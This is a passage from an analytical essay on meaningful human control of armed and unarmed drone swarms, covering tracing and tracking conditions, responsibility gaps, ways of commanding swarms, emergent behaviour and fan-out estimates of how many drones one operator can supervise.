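Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that these links may demand more than the original idea of tracing. For a force that wants fewer operators, the rule about ability and authority is probably the most useful of the four. It does not set the number of operators, but if having fewer of them reduces what each can check or stop, the force must also reduce what it holds that operator responsible for and find someone else who can take on the rest. Giving the operator the last word is no substitute because, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note, a driver with final authority over an autonomous car may have lost track of the road, and a manager with final authority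 over hiring may just sign what the software recommends.

### Control shared across planners, commanders and operators

Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed and talked with more than 50 military practitioners about targeting, argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that any account of human control should start from how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. Most discussion of meaningful control is about the operator and the weapon, which Ekelhof thinks is the wrong place to look. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an ICRC (Red Cross) blog, gives a worked example that involves no autonomous weapon.

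An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target, and specialists have estimated the damage to its surroundings. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, and presses the release when the aircraft's computer indicates the moment. The bombs then steer themselves by satellite. The pilot never sees the target, gathers intelligence about it or carries out a legal analysis.

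This pilot is uncomfortably similar to the operator with the light and the button, though the pilot's briefing on the target and the expected effects arguably sets the two apart. Ekelhof allows for both readings but concludes that control in such a mission belongs to the organisation. Planners, lawyers, commanders and pilots each exercise part of it at different times, and nobody makes a single decisive choice. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* reaches a similar view from an imagined strike that kills six non-combatants. In that scenario, the public debate focuses on whether the operator had control and hardly mentions the developers or the campaign planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

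Ekelhof is right about how armed forces work, and the point helps the case for reducing operators. If planners and commanders already hold much of the control, removing an operator need not remove much of it. But the F-16 example is an easy one, because people identified and checked the target, a building, before take-off. An armed swarm may find its targets after launch. Its planners will have approved an area and a type of target, but nobody will have examined the particular vehicle that a drone finds an hour later. A crew hunting for unexpected targets faces some of this difficulty too, and Ekelhof notes that the pilot's part in keeping the attack lawful may be very different in those missions.

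Sharing control can also hide the fact that nobody has it. If ten people each contribute a piece and assume that somebody else understands the whole, the process will still look reassuring in a diagram. Tracing guards against this by requiring at least one person who understands enough of the system to answer for it. Article 36 makes much the same demand in practical terms. Information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings may come from many people and machines, but it has to be brought together so that someone can make an informed judgement.

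### Two swarms with one operator each

A hypothetical case shows how the conditions work together. Two armed swarms each have 20 drones of the same make and one trained operator. Both are sent to find and destroy tanks in a valley, and neither may attack without its operator's approval. They differ only in the information they give their operators and in how they respond to orders.

The open swarm shows the operator an image of each proposed target, the features the software used to classify it as a tank, its level of confidence and what the cameras could not capture. If the operator orders a halt, every drone breaks off. The list-only swarm shows a column of grid references, each labelled "tank" with a box to tick. Once the operator ticks a box, the attack goes ahead.

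Suppose a farmer parks a tractor under some trees. The open swarm proposes it as a target because its engine is warm, but also shows that branches hid most of its shape. The operator asks for another pass, sees a trailer full of hay and rejects the target. When some families start walking down the valley road a little later, the operator halts the whole swarm. In the list-only swarm, the tractor is entry 14, below 13 real tanks. The entry looks like the others, so the operator approves it, and when the families appear, the operator cannot stop the attacks already approved.

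The open swarm meets the tracking condition reasonably well. Its behaviour changes when the facts change, as with the tractor, and when the operator has a new reason to stop, as with the families. Its operator could also satisfy the tracing condition if trained in the mistakes the drones tend to make. The list-only swarm fails on tracking, because neither a doubt about an entry nor a later change of mind can affect an attack. On tracing, its operator knows that others will blame them for a mistake but has no way to understand how one might happen. In the terms of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, this operator has the authority to approve attacks but lacks the ability to judge them.

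Both swarms have the same ratio of people to drones and an operator in the loop, so neither fact can explain the difference between them or settle whether a human is in control. Adding people to the list-only swarm would not help much. Even with 20 operators, one for each drone, each would still be ticking boxes without knowing what the boxes stood for.

The verdict needs qualifying for both swarms. The open swarm's display is useful only if the swarm estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A recogniser that had learned the wrong feature, as the wolf classifier did, could give a wrong identification with high confidence, and the display would then mislead the operator persuasively. The list-only swarm might be under the control of someone other than its operator. A commander who had good evidence that only tanks were in the valley, had seen the software tested on such ground and kept the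 mission short might satisfy the tracing condition. The operator's ticks would not be the source of that control, and the force should not cite them as evidence of it.

The ratio of drones to operators doesn't by itself determine whether control is meaningful, but a high ratio can undermine a good design because the operator has limited time to understand each proposal. Suppose that each drone in the open swarm proposes a target every ten minutes, making 120 proposals an hour, and that the operator needs two minutes to examine each one properly. The operator can examine 30 and must either leave the other 90 waiting or approve them on trust. An operator who approves them on trust is using the open swarm as if it were the list-only one, ignoring the helpful information on the screen. Five drones would produce 30 proposals an hour, which the operator could just manage with nothing else to do.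 Doubtful cases may also arrive together, since fog or smoke over the valley would affect most of the drones at once.

There is some evidence from guns and missiles that shoot down incoming threats that a supervisor can lose control in this way. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts concluded that human control of such systems had in some situations become "effectively meaningless". In later evidence to the Lords committee, Watts said that operators had changed from active controllers into passive supervisors, and that some had apparently lost both their awareness of the situation and a working understanding of how the system chose its targets. The comparison with swarms is imperfect because Watts put these difficulties down partly to the systems' speed, and most swarm missions are slower. But he also blamed the complexity of the systems' tasks and the demands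 of supervising them, and the operator of a large swarm is likely to face both.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a recent study of human-swarm teaming, similarly describes meaningful human control as "made by conditions, not by a human in the loop". These conditions are what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether operators can contest and override the system, and how their organisation appraises their decisions afterwards. Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University, wrote the study for a Dutch project that develops swarms for soldiers and emergency services.

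On this view, people and institutions need control over the mission's purpose and boundaries, morally significant classifications, and intervention "where feasible", but nobody has to direct every drone. Having fewer operators is therefore compatible with meaningful control in principle. The study reviews other people's research and deals mainly with disaster response, so it cannot show that these conditions can be met in combat. An enemy who jams radio signals may make intervention unfeasible just when it matters, and under Longo's qualification, control could still count as meaningful even though nobody could intervene.

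The tractor example shows why Longo's point about appraisal matters. The list-only swarm's log would record that a named operator approved entry 14 at a certain time, but not that the operator had no way of knowing what entry 14 was. Anyone reading the log later would see an approved attack and might well conclude that a human had been in control.

### Who answers for a mistaken attack

If the list-only swarm kills the farmer, it is hard to say who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harms done by learning machines whose behaviour neither their makers nor their users could predict. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that the programmers of an autonomous weapon cannot foresee what it will do, the commander cannot control it once it is choosing its own targets, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He thought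 that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Longo describes how the gap arises in an ordinary organisation. The designers say they built only an early framework, the quality assurance team says it confirmed that the system met its requirements, the managers say they relied on expert advice, and the operator says the system acted autonomously. All of these excuses may be true. Drawing on work by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, Longo distinguishes four gaps. In the first three, nobody can fairly be blamed, nobody can explain the decision to those it affected, or no public body accounts for it to citizens. In the fourth, nobody had the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm beforehand. This last gap is the most serious for the farmer, who gains little from a good inquiry. Santoni de Sio and van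 den Hoven likewise insist that tracing is meant to ensure somebody will act before things go wrong, not merely to find somebody to accuse.

In practice, institutions under pressure usually blame someone, and it tends to be the person nearest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the people who built it. The list-only operator could easily be blamed in this way because their name is in the log. Cutting the number of operators may also make this worse, because if one person approved every attack by 20 drones, that person is the only operator to blame.

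For this reason, Enemark includes fairness in the definition of control. If the rules assign blame in advance to someone who could neither understand the system nor intervene in it, that person is a "predesignated scapegoat". Blaming the operator is unjust, and once an inquiry has done so, the real source of the mistake is likely to stay in the software, where it can affect the next mission.

Those who doubt that there is a gap usually argue that the commander is responsible. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that in many situations a state could lawfully use weapons that find and attack targets without direct human input, if it followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons. Commanders who follow the procedure will send a weapon only where it does what they intend. If a commander sends it elsewhere and it kills civilians, the fault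 lies in that decision, and the commander is accountable for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the attack in time or space, and that established duties help to make people responsible. But they doubt that commanders will know enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to Saxon, a general would have to judge, before using an autonomous weapon, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether the mission needed closer supervision, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators had been trained. A procedure that requires a general to consider all this does not guarantee that the general is able to.

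Roorda's reply therefore works for some weapons and some commanders. If a commander understands the swarm and the ground it will fly over, there is no responsibility gap, however few operators there are. The procedure still identifies a commander who lacks that understanding as responsible, but that commander is in much the same position as the operator with the list. The difficulty is partly legal. A state can pay compensation even if nobody was at fault, but criminal guilt usually depends on what the accused knew and intended, and a court may find that an honest commander who did not understand what the swarm would do had neither the knowledge nor the intent.

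### Is the concept too vague, and are outcomes more important?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that the concept is popular because it has no clear meaning. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, observes that the idea gained support immediately, but nobody knew what it meant. States with opposite policies can all endorse it without changing anything.

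Article 36 answered critics of the word "meaningful" in 2016 by saying that it was always a placeholder. The term rested on two premises, that a machine using force with no human control is unacceptable, and that pressing a button without understanding is not control in any substantial sense. More is therefore needed, and "meaningful" marks the threshold, which states still have to define. Critics who prefer "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have to define those words too, so their objection applies equally to Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement.

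This answer was fair in 2016 but is weaker ten years later, because a placeholder should eventually be replaced. Still, the theories have given the concept more content than the objection suggests. Under every version, neither the operator with the light and the button nor the operator with the list has meaningful control. People still disagree about the middle ground, such as how reliably a swarm must track the facts and how much its commander must understand. Those are questions of degree, which people settle all the time, for example when they set the standard for a pilot's licence.

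Enemark suggests letting the standard vary with the target and the surroundings, as the British one does. Where the danger of trusting the machine too much is high, the operator should be in the loop. Where a long opportunity to intervene matters less, an operator on the loop may be enough, and some situations may be too risky for either. Enemark also wants control to be part of the design. If an operator can hand the choice of targets to the software by flicking a switch, human control is less meaningful, because a tired or frightened crew could easily give it away. Article 36 itself no longer relies on the phrase "meaningful human control" alone. Its May 2024 submission called for a treaty that would prohibit systems that target people directly and impose positive obligations on the use of other systems (Article 36, 2024).

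A deeper objection is that control is the wrong thing to care about. Soldiers have often killed civilians out of fear or anger, and software feels neither. If an autonomous swarm killed fewer civilians than a closely supervised one, insisting on supervision would seem perverse, and a state might even have a duty to do without it. Enemark rejects this argument. Faster weapons might make wars escalate more easily, so fewer wrongful deaths in each incident could still add up to more deaths overall. Judging software against soldiers' past conduct also ignores the possibility that soldiers could improve. Enemark's main reply, made on principle, is that software can recognise the shape of a rifle but does not judge who is carrying it and why, and cannot decide to show mercy to an enemy whom the rules permit it to kill.

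The reply of principle will not convince somebody who cares only about the number of deaths, because a machine with no moral judgement might make fewer mistakes than a person who has it. The theory of tracking suggests a reply that even this critic should accept. Evidence about outcomes always comes from particular conditions and may not hold in others. The wolf classifier had a perfect record until it was shown a husky in snow. In war the enemy changes the conditions on purpose, with decoys, camouflage and jamming. Somebody has to judge whether conditions still resemble those in which the swarm did well, and be able to stop it if they don't. That judgement takes the understanding that tracing requires. A good record may therefore justify asking the operator to approve fewer attacks, but not a mission in which nobody understands the swarm well enough to know when that record no longer applies.

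## How people give orders to a swarm

The way an operator gives orders to a swarm partly determines how well they understand it and how easily they can correct it. Suppose 20 unarmed drones have to find the crew of a helicopter that has crashed in a wooded valley. An operator could fly each drone by hand, type one sentence and leave the rest to software, or use one of several methods in between. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) point out that even a highly autonomous swarm needs instructions from people. But they consider direct control of every drone impossible and counterproductive, so people have to direct the group as a whole.

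*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, describes the operator's effort with a notation from computer science. If each of n drones needs its own attention, the effort is O(n), and 20 drones take 20 times the work of one. If a single action commands the whole group, such as drawing the search area on a map, the effort is O(1), the same for 20 drones as for 200. The effort can grow faster than the number of drones when they depend on each other but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when several robots push one heavy box and the operator has to manage every interaction. A force that wants fewer operators needs orders close to O(1), which leave most of the detail to software.

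### Five ways to command the search

The methods below run from the most direct to the least.

| Method | The operator decides | Software decides | The operator sees | How an order can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting | Every movement of one drone | How to keep it stable | Its camera picture | The picture is late, so the operator steers by an old view |
| Routes | The points each drone flies through | How to fly between them | Drones and routes on a map | The map is out of date, or a change arrives after the drone has passed the point |
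| Prepared behaviour | What the group does, and when | Each drone's path and spacing | The group's shape and progress | The behaviour is not what its name suggested, or the last one is still under way |
| Goal and constraints | What to achieve and what to avoid | Tasks, routes and which drone does what | A plan, progress and alerts | The software takes a word in another sense, or a new goal reaches only some drones |
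| Leader or shared settings | The leader's path, or values such as spacing | How the other drones respond | The leader clearly, the rest less so | The effect spreads slowly, or in a form nobody wanted |

Piloting one drone gives the operator the most control over that drone but the least over the swarm, because the other 19 have to fly without the operator's input. Verbruggen (2019) adds in *The Question of Swarms Control* that piloting requires continuous updates and little or no signal delay. Preset routes are easy to check before launch, but the operator has to draw 20 of them, and redraw them if the crew have walked away from the wreck. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. None existed, because the drones worked out their paths in the air. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the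 planners had to think instead in terms of a "box" of airspace within which the drones could fly.

An operator can also choose a prepared behaviour, such as "spread out", "gather" or "follow the river". Verbruggen expected this to be the most common method on the battlefield and cited the US Naval Postgraduate School's work on "playbooks" of ready-made tactics. An operator can use a playbook quickly, but it reflects what its designers intended and may not contain what the operator needs. Verbruggen drew a similar contrast between two American air defence systems. Commanders of the naval system Aegis write specific rules for each mission, whereas a Patriot crew picks from pre-programmed modes on a display and has less freedom to adapt the system to the situation.

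Operators also have to predict what a behaviour will do in a particular place. People can learn to do this, but they still make mistakes. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, participants looked at a simulated swarm among obstacles and chose whether it should disperse or gather to cover the most ground. Over 50 trials, their share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent or so they would have scored by guessing.

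When the operator states a goal, software works out the tasks. In a sample order from the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 concept note, the machine was to go to a map square, watch a specified area, report enemy units and otherwise send only a status update every three days. At the time, programmers had to define each term in such an order beforehand. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a swarm told to look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them. Somebody had to specify what counted as a red thing and as a boundary. They thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill".

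Language models have since made it much easier to give orders in ordinary words. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by their company, MSBAI, which has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A language model translates what the operator wants into a structured internal language, and a separate rules engine checks every consequential action and can block it. The rules don't catch a misread order if the resulting actions stay within the limits. For example, if the commander wants "the valley" searched, the software might leave out a farm at the upper end, where the crew may have gone for help. The operator is more likely to notice the omission if the software marks the area it plans to search on a map before launch, because a written confirmation that it will search the valley would look right whether or not the farm was included.

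The least direct methods change a few drones, or the settings they share, and let the effect spread. An operator can steer one drone as a leader for its neighbours to follow. In studies that Kolling and colleagues review, operators generally had better control if the other drones could recognise the leader. But when the drones' sensors made large errors, control was better if the others could not tell the leader apart and it influenced them by shifting the average speed and heading of the drones around it.

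Shared settings include the distance between drones and, in one simulated design, a "personality" with traits such as conformity. The operator of that swarm could mark parts of the map as likely to contain targets, but this was more a suggestion than a military order, because whether a drone acted on it depended on its conformity setting. According to Verbruggen, designers mostly fix such settings during development because the effects of changing them are hard to predict.

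### Emergent behaviour

The effects are hard to predict because of emergence, in which a group's behaviour follows from local rules although no single drone's program states it. The standard example is a flock. To animate birds for computer graphics, Craig Reynolds programmed each simulated bird to avoid collisions, match its neighbours' velocity and stay near the middle of them. The birds formed a flock, although nothing in their programs described one.

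A small change to the rules can change how the whole group moves. One model of animal groups uses three distances to determine whether an individual moves away from its neighbours, lines up with them or moves towards them. Depending on these distances and the starting positions, the group mills about, circles in a ring or travels in one direction. Search drones with similar rules might circle one clearing when the operator expected them to sweep the valley, even though every drone was working as programmed.

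Emergence makes a swarm hard to test. Engineers can confirm that each drone meets its specification, but according to Verbruggen this does not show how the group will behave. The number of possible interactions grows exponentially as drones join, and designers build some randomness into each drone so that the drones do not all do the same thing at once. Developers usually find suitable rules by trial and error. They test these rules mostly in simulations or laboratories, which lack the noise and changing conditions that cause much of the unpredictability.

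Correction is difficult for the same reason. An operator can change a single drone's bad route, but if a flock circles the wrong clearing, the plan contains no instruction to circle that the operator could delete. The operator has to change something else and see how the group reacts. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may even be difficult to abort a mission when such a swarm behaves dangerously.

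Operators can also do better by waiting between orders, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence". After an order to turn, a flock needs time to regain its cohesion, and another order too soon may split it. In a target search that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm settle. *Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) reports another experiment, in which simple autonomous swarms outperformed human operators in open surroundings, but operators adapted better to complex surroundings with obstacles. An operator would therefore probably be more useful in a wooded valley than over open moorland.

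In its 2018 concept note, the ministry gave people the job of watching for emergent effects that depart from their goals. Somebody should do this, but the experiments suggest people find it hard. A worried operator's natural response is to send another order, which may make things worse.

Designers can make a swarm more predictable by changing how it receives orders. In a centralised swarm, one drone receives the order and gives each of the others a task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate this design as relatively predictable. However, losing that drone could cripple the swarm unless another takes over, for example the one with the lowest tail number. If the operator instead broadcasts the order and the drones work out the details among themselves, the swarm responds faster and copes better with losses, but it is harder to predict and influence. No design in their comparison was best in every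 respect. For a rescue with no enemy present, predictability probably matters more than resilience to attack.

Much of this research assumes that each drone is simple, which is becoming less true. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops swarms in Abu Dhabi, argues that compact and fairly cheap robots can now perceive much more and need outside control in fewer situations. Such drones could follow an explicit shared plan and rely less on emergence. They could also have more options, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that more sophisticated systems were generally harder to predict.

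### One search from order to report

Suppose the operator of the helicopter search states a goal, the software divides up the work, and the radio link holds throughout. A person can then change or stop the mission at each of these stages:

1. The commander wants the crew found before dark, with the drones kept clear of the rescue helicopter's approach. The commander can change these terms or cancel the mission.
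2. The operator enters the order, and the software shows a plan with 20 search areas on a map. The operator can correct a misreading, redraw the boundary or reject the plan.
3. The operator launches the drones, and can hold back some or all of them if, say, the wind has risen.
4. While the drones search, the operator can move some of them elsewhere, choose another behaviour or recall them all. A phone call from a farmer who saw smoke might be a reason to do so.
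5. One drone fails, and the other 19 divide up its area. The operator can accept this, change it, or end the search if the others may have the same fault.
6. A drone detects something warm under the trees and sends a picture. The operator can dismiss it, order a second pass or take control of the camera.
7. The operator identifies two survivors and reports to the commander, who can send rescuers, extend the search or end it. The operator then recalls the drones.

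The farmer's call is an example of what a person contributes to a swarm. Barca notes in *A review of human swarm interaction* that an operator can supply information the swarm's sensors cannot, correct failures, and take responsibility for decisions in risky tasks.

The operator has the most influence before launch, when there is time to think and one correction on the map can change the whole mission. After launch, the operator has to notice a problem before correcting it. In one experiment in Kolling and colleagues' survey, people who saw only the swarm's centre and average heading performed about as well as those who saw every drone's position. A simple display may therefore be enough to steer a swarm, but it would not show that one drone was searching the wrong area.

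The order to stop also has to be defined before launch, because it could mean hover, land or fly home. A hovering drone drains its battery, one that lands in a forest may be lost, and 20 drones flying home at once need separate paths.

### What teaming adds to supervision

In that search the operator is mainly a supervisor who sets a task, watches and steps in. In teaming, the machines also have to make suggestions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on this in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that CODE's uncrewed vehicles recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or send the group to collect more data. They liken the group to a basketball team, whose highly capable members share a plan and need little communication to follow it. CODE's manager did not regard it as a swarm.

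A shared goal here means that the software has some representation of the mission's purpose and can use it to choose what to propose. A drone with only a search pattern would turn back at the edge of its area. One that also had the goal of finding the crew might propose following a trail of footprints across the boundary, and the operator could then decide.

Teaming also lets work shift between people and machines. In its 2018 note, the ministry wanted systems to monitor the operator's mental workload and take over some tasks when the workload became too high. It also wanted operators to be able to increase automation quickly, leave drones on low-risk tasks and turn to whatever was important or ambiguous. In the helicopter search, 19 drones could carry on while the operator examined the warm shape under the trees. Alerts would have to come early enough for the operator to understand the situation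 and decide what to do. The ministry wanted preset limits on who could take over what. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room might, with permission, briefly aim an aircraft's camera, but should not be able to fly the aircraft.

The drawback is that the machines get the most freedom when the operator is busiest and least likely to notice a mistake. It would be safer if people agreed beforehand which tasks the software could take on and the display always showed which ones it had taken.

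Machines that report their uncertainty can help a busy operator decide where to look, as in the earlier example of the tractor under the trees. Because a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer when conditions are unfamiliar, Grosvenor and colleagues recommend an independent check. In the tractor example, this could be a second drone with a different kind of sensor.

### Whether "team" is the right word

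The word "team" may suggest more than the machines can do, and an operator who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to notice whatever a colleague would. A soldier who came across an injured farmer while looking for the helicopter crew would report it without being told to, but a drone might fly on unless its designers had provided for the case. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines had no semantic understanding and that it was disputed whether they would ever grasp an operator's intent. Language models have weakened this objection, since they handle ordinary sentences well. But a machine still cannot take responsibility, and in the 2018 note the ministry reserved risk assessment for people.

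One reply is that teaming is a way of dividing work and authority, regardless of how much the machine understands. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems, which has a commercial interest in the idea, argues along these lines in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026). It imagines a mission in which a team of drones finds a target, plans a route and selects a drone for the strike, then stops for a human decision. The company compares this with a human drone operator, who also works within set permissions and refers other decisions to superiors.

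The comparison is fair as far as permissions go. According to BAE's description of the design, a fixed layer of software checks every proposed action against limits such as the rules of engagement and the need for human authorisation. The drones stopped because somebody had written a rule, though BAE writes that they "knew" the decision was not theirs. A human operator might also stop when something looked wrong that no rule covered, and the word "team" can misleadingly imply that the drones would too.

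The ministry has kept the term. In *Decision-making*, a note for a ministry project on future command, Walker and Smeddle (2024) refer to "human-machine teamed decision-makers", which does not make clear who decides.

### Recent interfaces

Developers disagree about how much direct control to give the operator. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps full direct control available. The operator wears a headset showing a three-dimensional miniature of the site, and can fly a drone by hand, edit its route or leave it on automatic. The operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue, return home or hold position.

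Six experienced pilots tried the system in a simulated building inspection with up to 15 drones. An earlier version automatically centred on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the final version zooms in more gently. The system also shows each drone's mode the same way on every display, to keep operators from mistaking a drone on automatic for one they are flying. The pilots still became less aware of the situation as the fleet grew. The study was small and covered a carefully planned task in stable surroundings, so its results may not carry over to combat.

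BAE Systems wants operators to give up most direct control. *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (BAE Systems, 2026) promotes a controller that lets one person state an objective in spoken or written language and leaves the swarm to work out how to achieve it. If the swarm loses a drone, the others reorganise and continue. Speech is a quick way to recall a swarm, but a search boundary is easier to draw than to describe, so operators would probably still want a map.

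The company concedes that swarms are "a long way from being deployed in reality", although it reports demonstrations with several air and ground systems. It does not say how often the software misread an order or whether the operator noticed in time. It also gives no measurements to support its claim that capability can grow without adding to the operator's workload. The claim is plausible while one order serves the whole swarm, but Kolling and colleagues expect complex tasks to require operators to split a swarm into smaller groups and attend to each one separately.

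## How many drones one operator can supervise

Even if one order can direct a whole swarm, the operator still has to deal with drones that stop, stray or lose contact. Fan-out is the number of drones one operator can handle at once. Researchers have estimated it with a short formula and tested it with simulated and real vehicles, and their results range from one drone to more than a hundred.

### The fan-out formula

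Suppose a drone searching a valley can fly usefully for 90 seconds before it needs help, perhaps because it has finished its leg of the search or met a line of trees. The operator then takes 10 seconds to see the problem and send a new order. The drone's neglect time (NT), or how long it works well unattended, is 90 seconds, and the interaction time (IT), or how long each intervention takes, is 10 seconds.

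The drone needs the operator for 10 seconds in every 100, so it takes up a tenth of the operator's attention, and ten such drones take up all of it. In general, each drone needs the fraction IT/(NT + IT), which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call "robot attention demand". Fan-out (FO) is 1 divided by that fraction:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

In the example, 90/10 + 1 = 10, so nine drones fly unattended while the operator helps the tenth. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A car needs almost constant steering, so nobody can drive two at once, but a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup.

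The formula is too optimistic, according to Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, because a drone that needs help may have to wait for it. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones get into difficulty together, one of them has to queue. The operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

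FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out is 90/(10 + 20) + 1 = 4. This wait cuts the number of drones the operator can supervise from ten to four, even though the drones are as capable as before and the operator solves each problem just as fast.

This version treats waiting as time the operator has lost. That is reasonable if the operator was looking at the wrong part of the screen. It is less reasonable for queues, because an operator who keeps one drone waiting is usually helping another, which the formula already counts as interaction time. Queues also tend to be shorter with fewer drones, so a waiting time measured with ten drones would probably be too long for four. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, but for these reasons the limit may sometimes be too low.

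### What the formula leaves out

The formula works with averages, so an operator can manage ten drones only if they need attention at even intervals. If a gust of wind stops all ten at once, the last will wait 90 seconds while the operator deals with the other nine. The simple version also leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, a 70 per cent limit would reduce ten drones to seven, even if none ever had to wait.

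Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows. Remembering takes longer when the robots' situations differ, such as when one drone is filming a bridge and another is following a lorry. If these delays raised the interaction time in the example from 10 seconds to 15, fan-out would fall to seven.

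Neglect time is just as hard to measure, because it depends on the operator as well as the drone. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without an operator, by placing simulated robots at random, giving them random goals and timing how long they kept making progress. The results were consistently too high, because human operators redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end. Operators also gave the robots shorter tasks than necessary, because they didn't trust them to handle small problems. A manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can operate unattended may therefore overstate how long a soldier will leave it alone.

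Fan-out also depends on the standard of performance chosen, and a lower standard produces a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. If the search drones flew at half speed, the operator could leave each one for 180 seconds, and fan-out would rise from 10 to 19. But the operator would still start only one new leg every ten seconds, so the 19 slow drones would search no more ground than the ten fast ones. A force could therefore meet a target for drones per operator by slowing its drones, without searching any more ground.

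The formula leaves out fatigue, so it gives the same result for the first minute of a mission as for the third hour. It also leaves out crowding. Olsen and Goodrich point out that robots starting from the same corner get in each other's way, so extra robots may add work for the operator without speeding up the task.

The formula counts things that need separate attention, and its biggest omission for a swarm is that drones can be directed as a group. If 20 drones respond to a single order and manage their own spacing, the neglect and interaction times apply to the group, and fan-out is a number of groups. With the same 90 and 10 seconds, one operator could direct ten groups, or 200 drones. This holds only while the groups deal with their own failures. A drone that drops out and needs individual help counts separately again, possibly when the operator is already busy.

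### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell list early simulation studies in which one person could control from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. The limit depended partly on how automated the vehicles were. Any single figure, such as five, would hold only for a particular task and design.

Their own experiment is useful mainly for showing where the operator's time goes. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving members of the armed forces, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the pace was probably more demanding than in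 a real strike.

Cummings and Mitchell gave the participants four versions of the software, with three people using each. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third version also warned of busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

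Most of the waiting came from problems nobody had noticed, which accounted for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting, the estimated number of drones per operator fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. They calculated these limits from the recorded times and did not test them with more or fewer than four drones per person.

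Users of the software that suggested improvements became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even four drones. Each group had only three people, so this could be partly chance. But designers who expect such advice to let one operator supervise more drones have some reason for caution, because reading it takes up the operator's time.

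Waiting reduced the estimate least, by 36 per cent, in the version where the computer fired unless the operator objected. But these operators had the least control over the weapons. The experiment measured how long the drones waited, not whether operators vetoed the shots they should have vetoed, so a drone that fired at the wrong target on schedule would not have added to the waiting time.

### One operator and a hundred robots

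The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small aircraft and ground robots in mock towns where the US Army trains. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one team's work in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. The programme called the robots' operator the "swarm commander".

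The operator wore a virtual reality headset and mostly chose prepared behaviours, such as surveying a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles and planned their routes. The aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, but aircraft that ran low could arrange their own replacements. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said this kind of behaviour makes such large numbers possible. In the formula, it lengthens neglect time and lets one interaction serve many vehicles.

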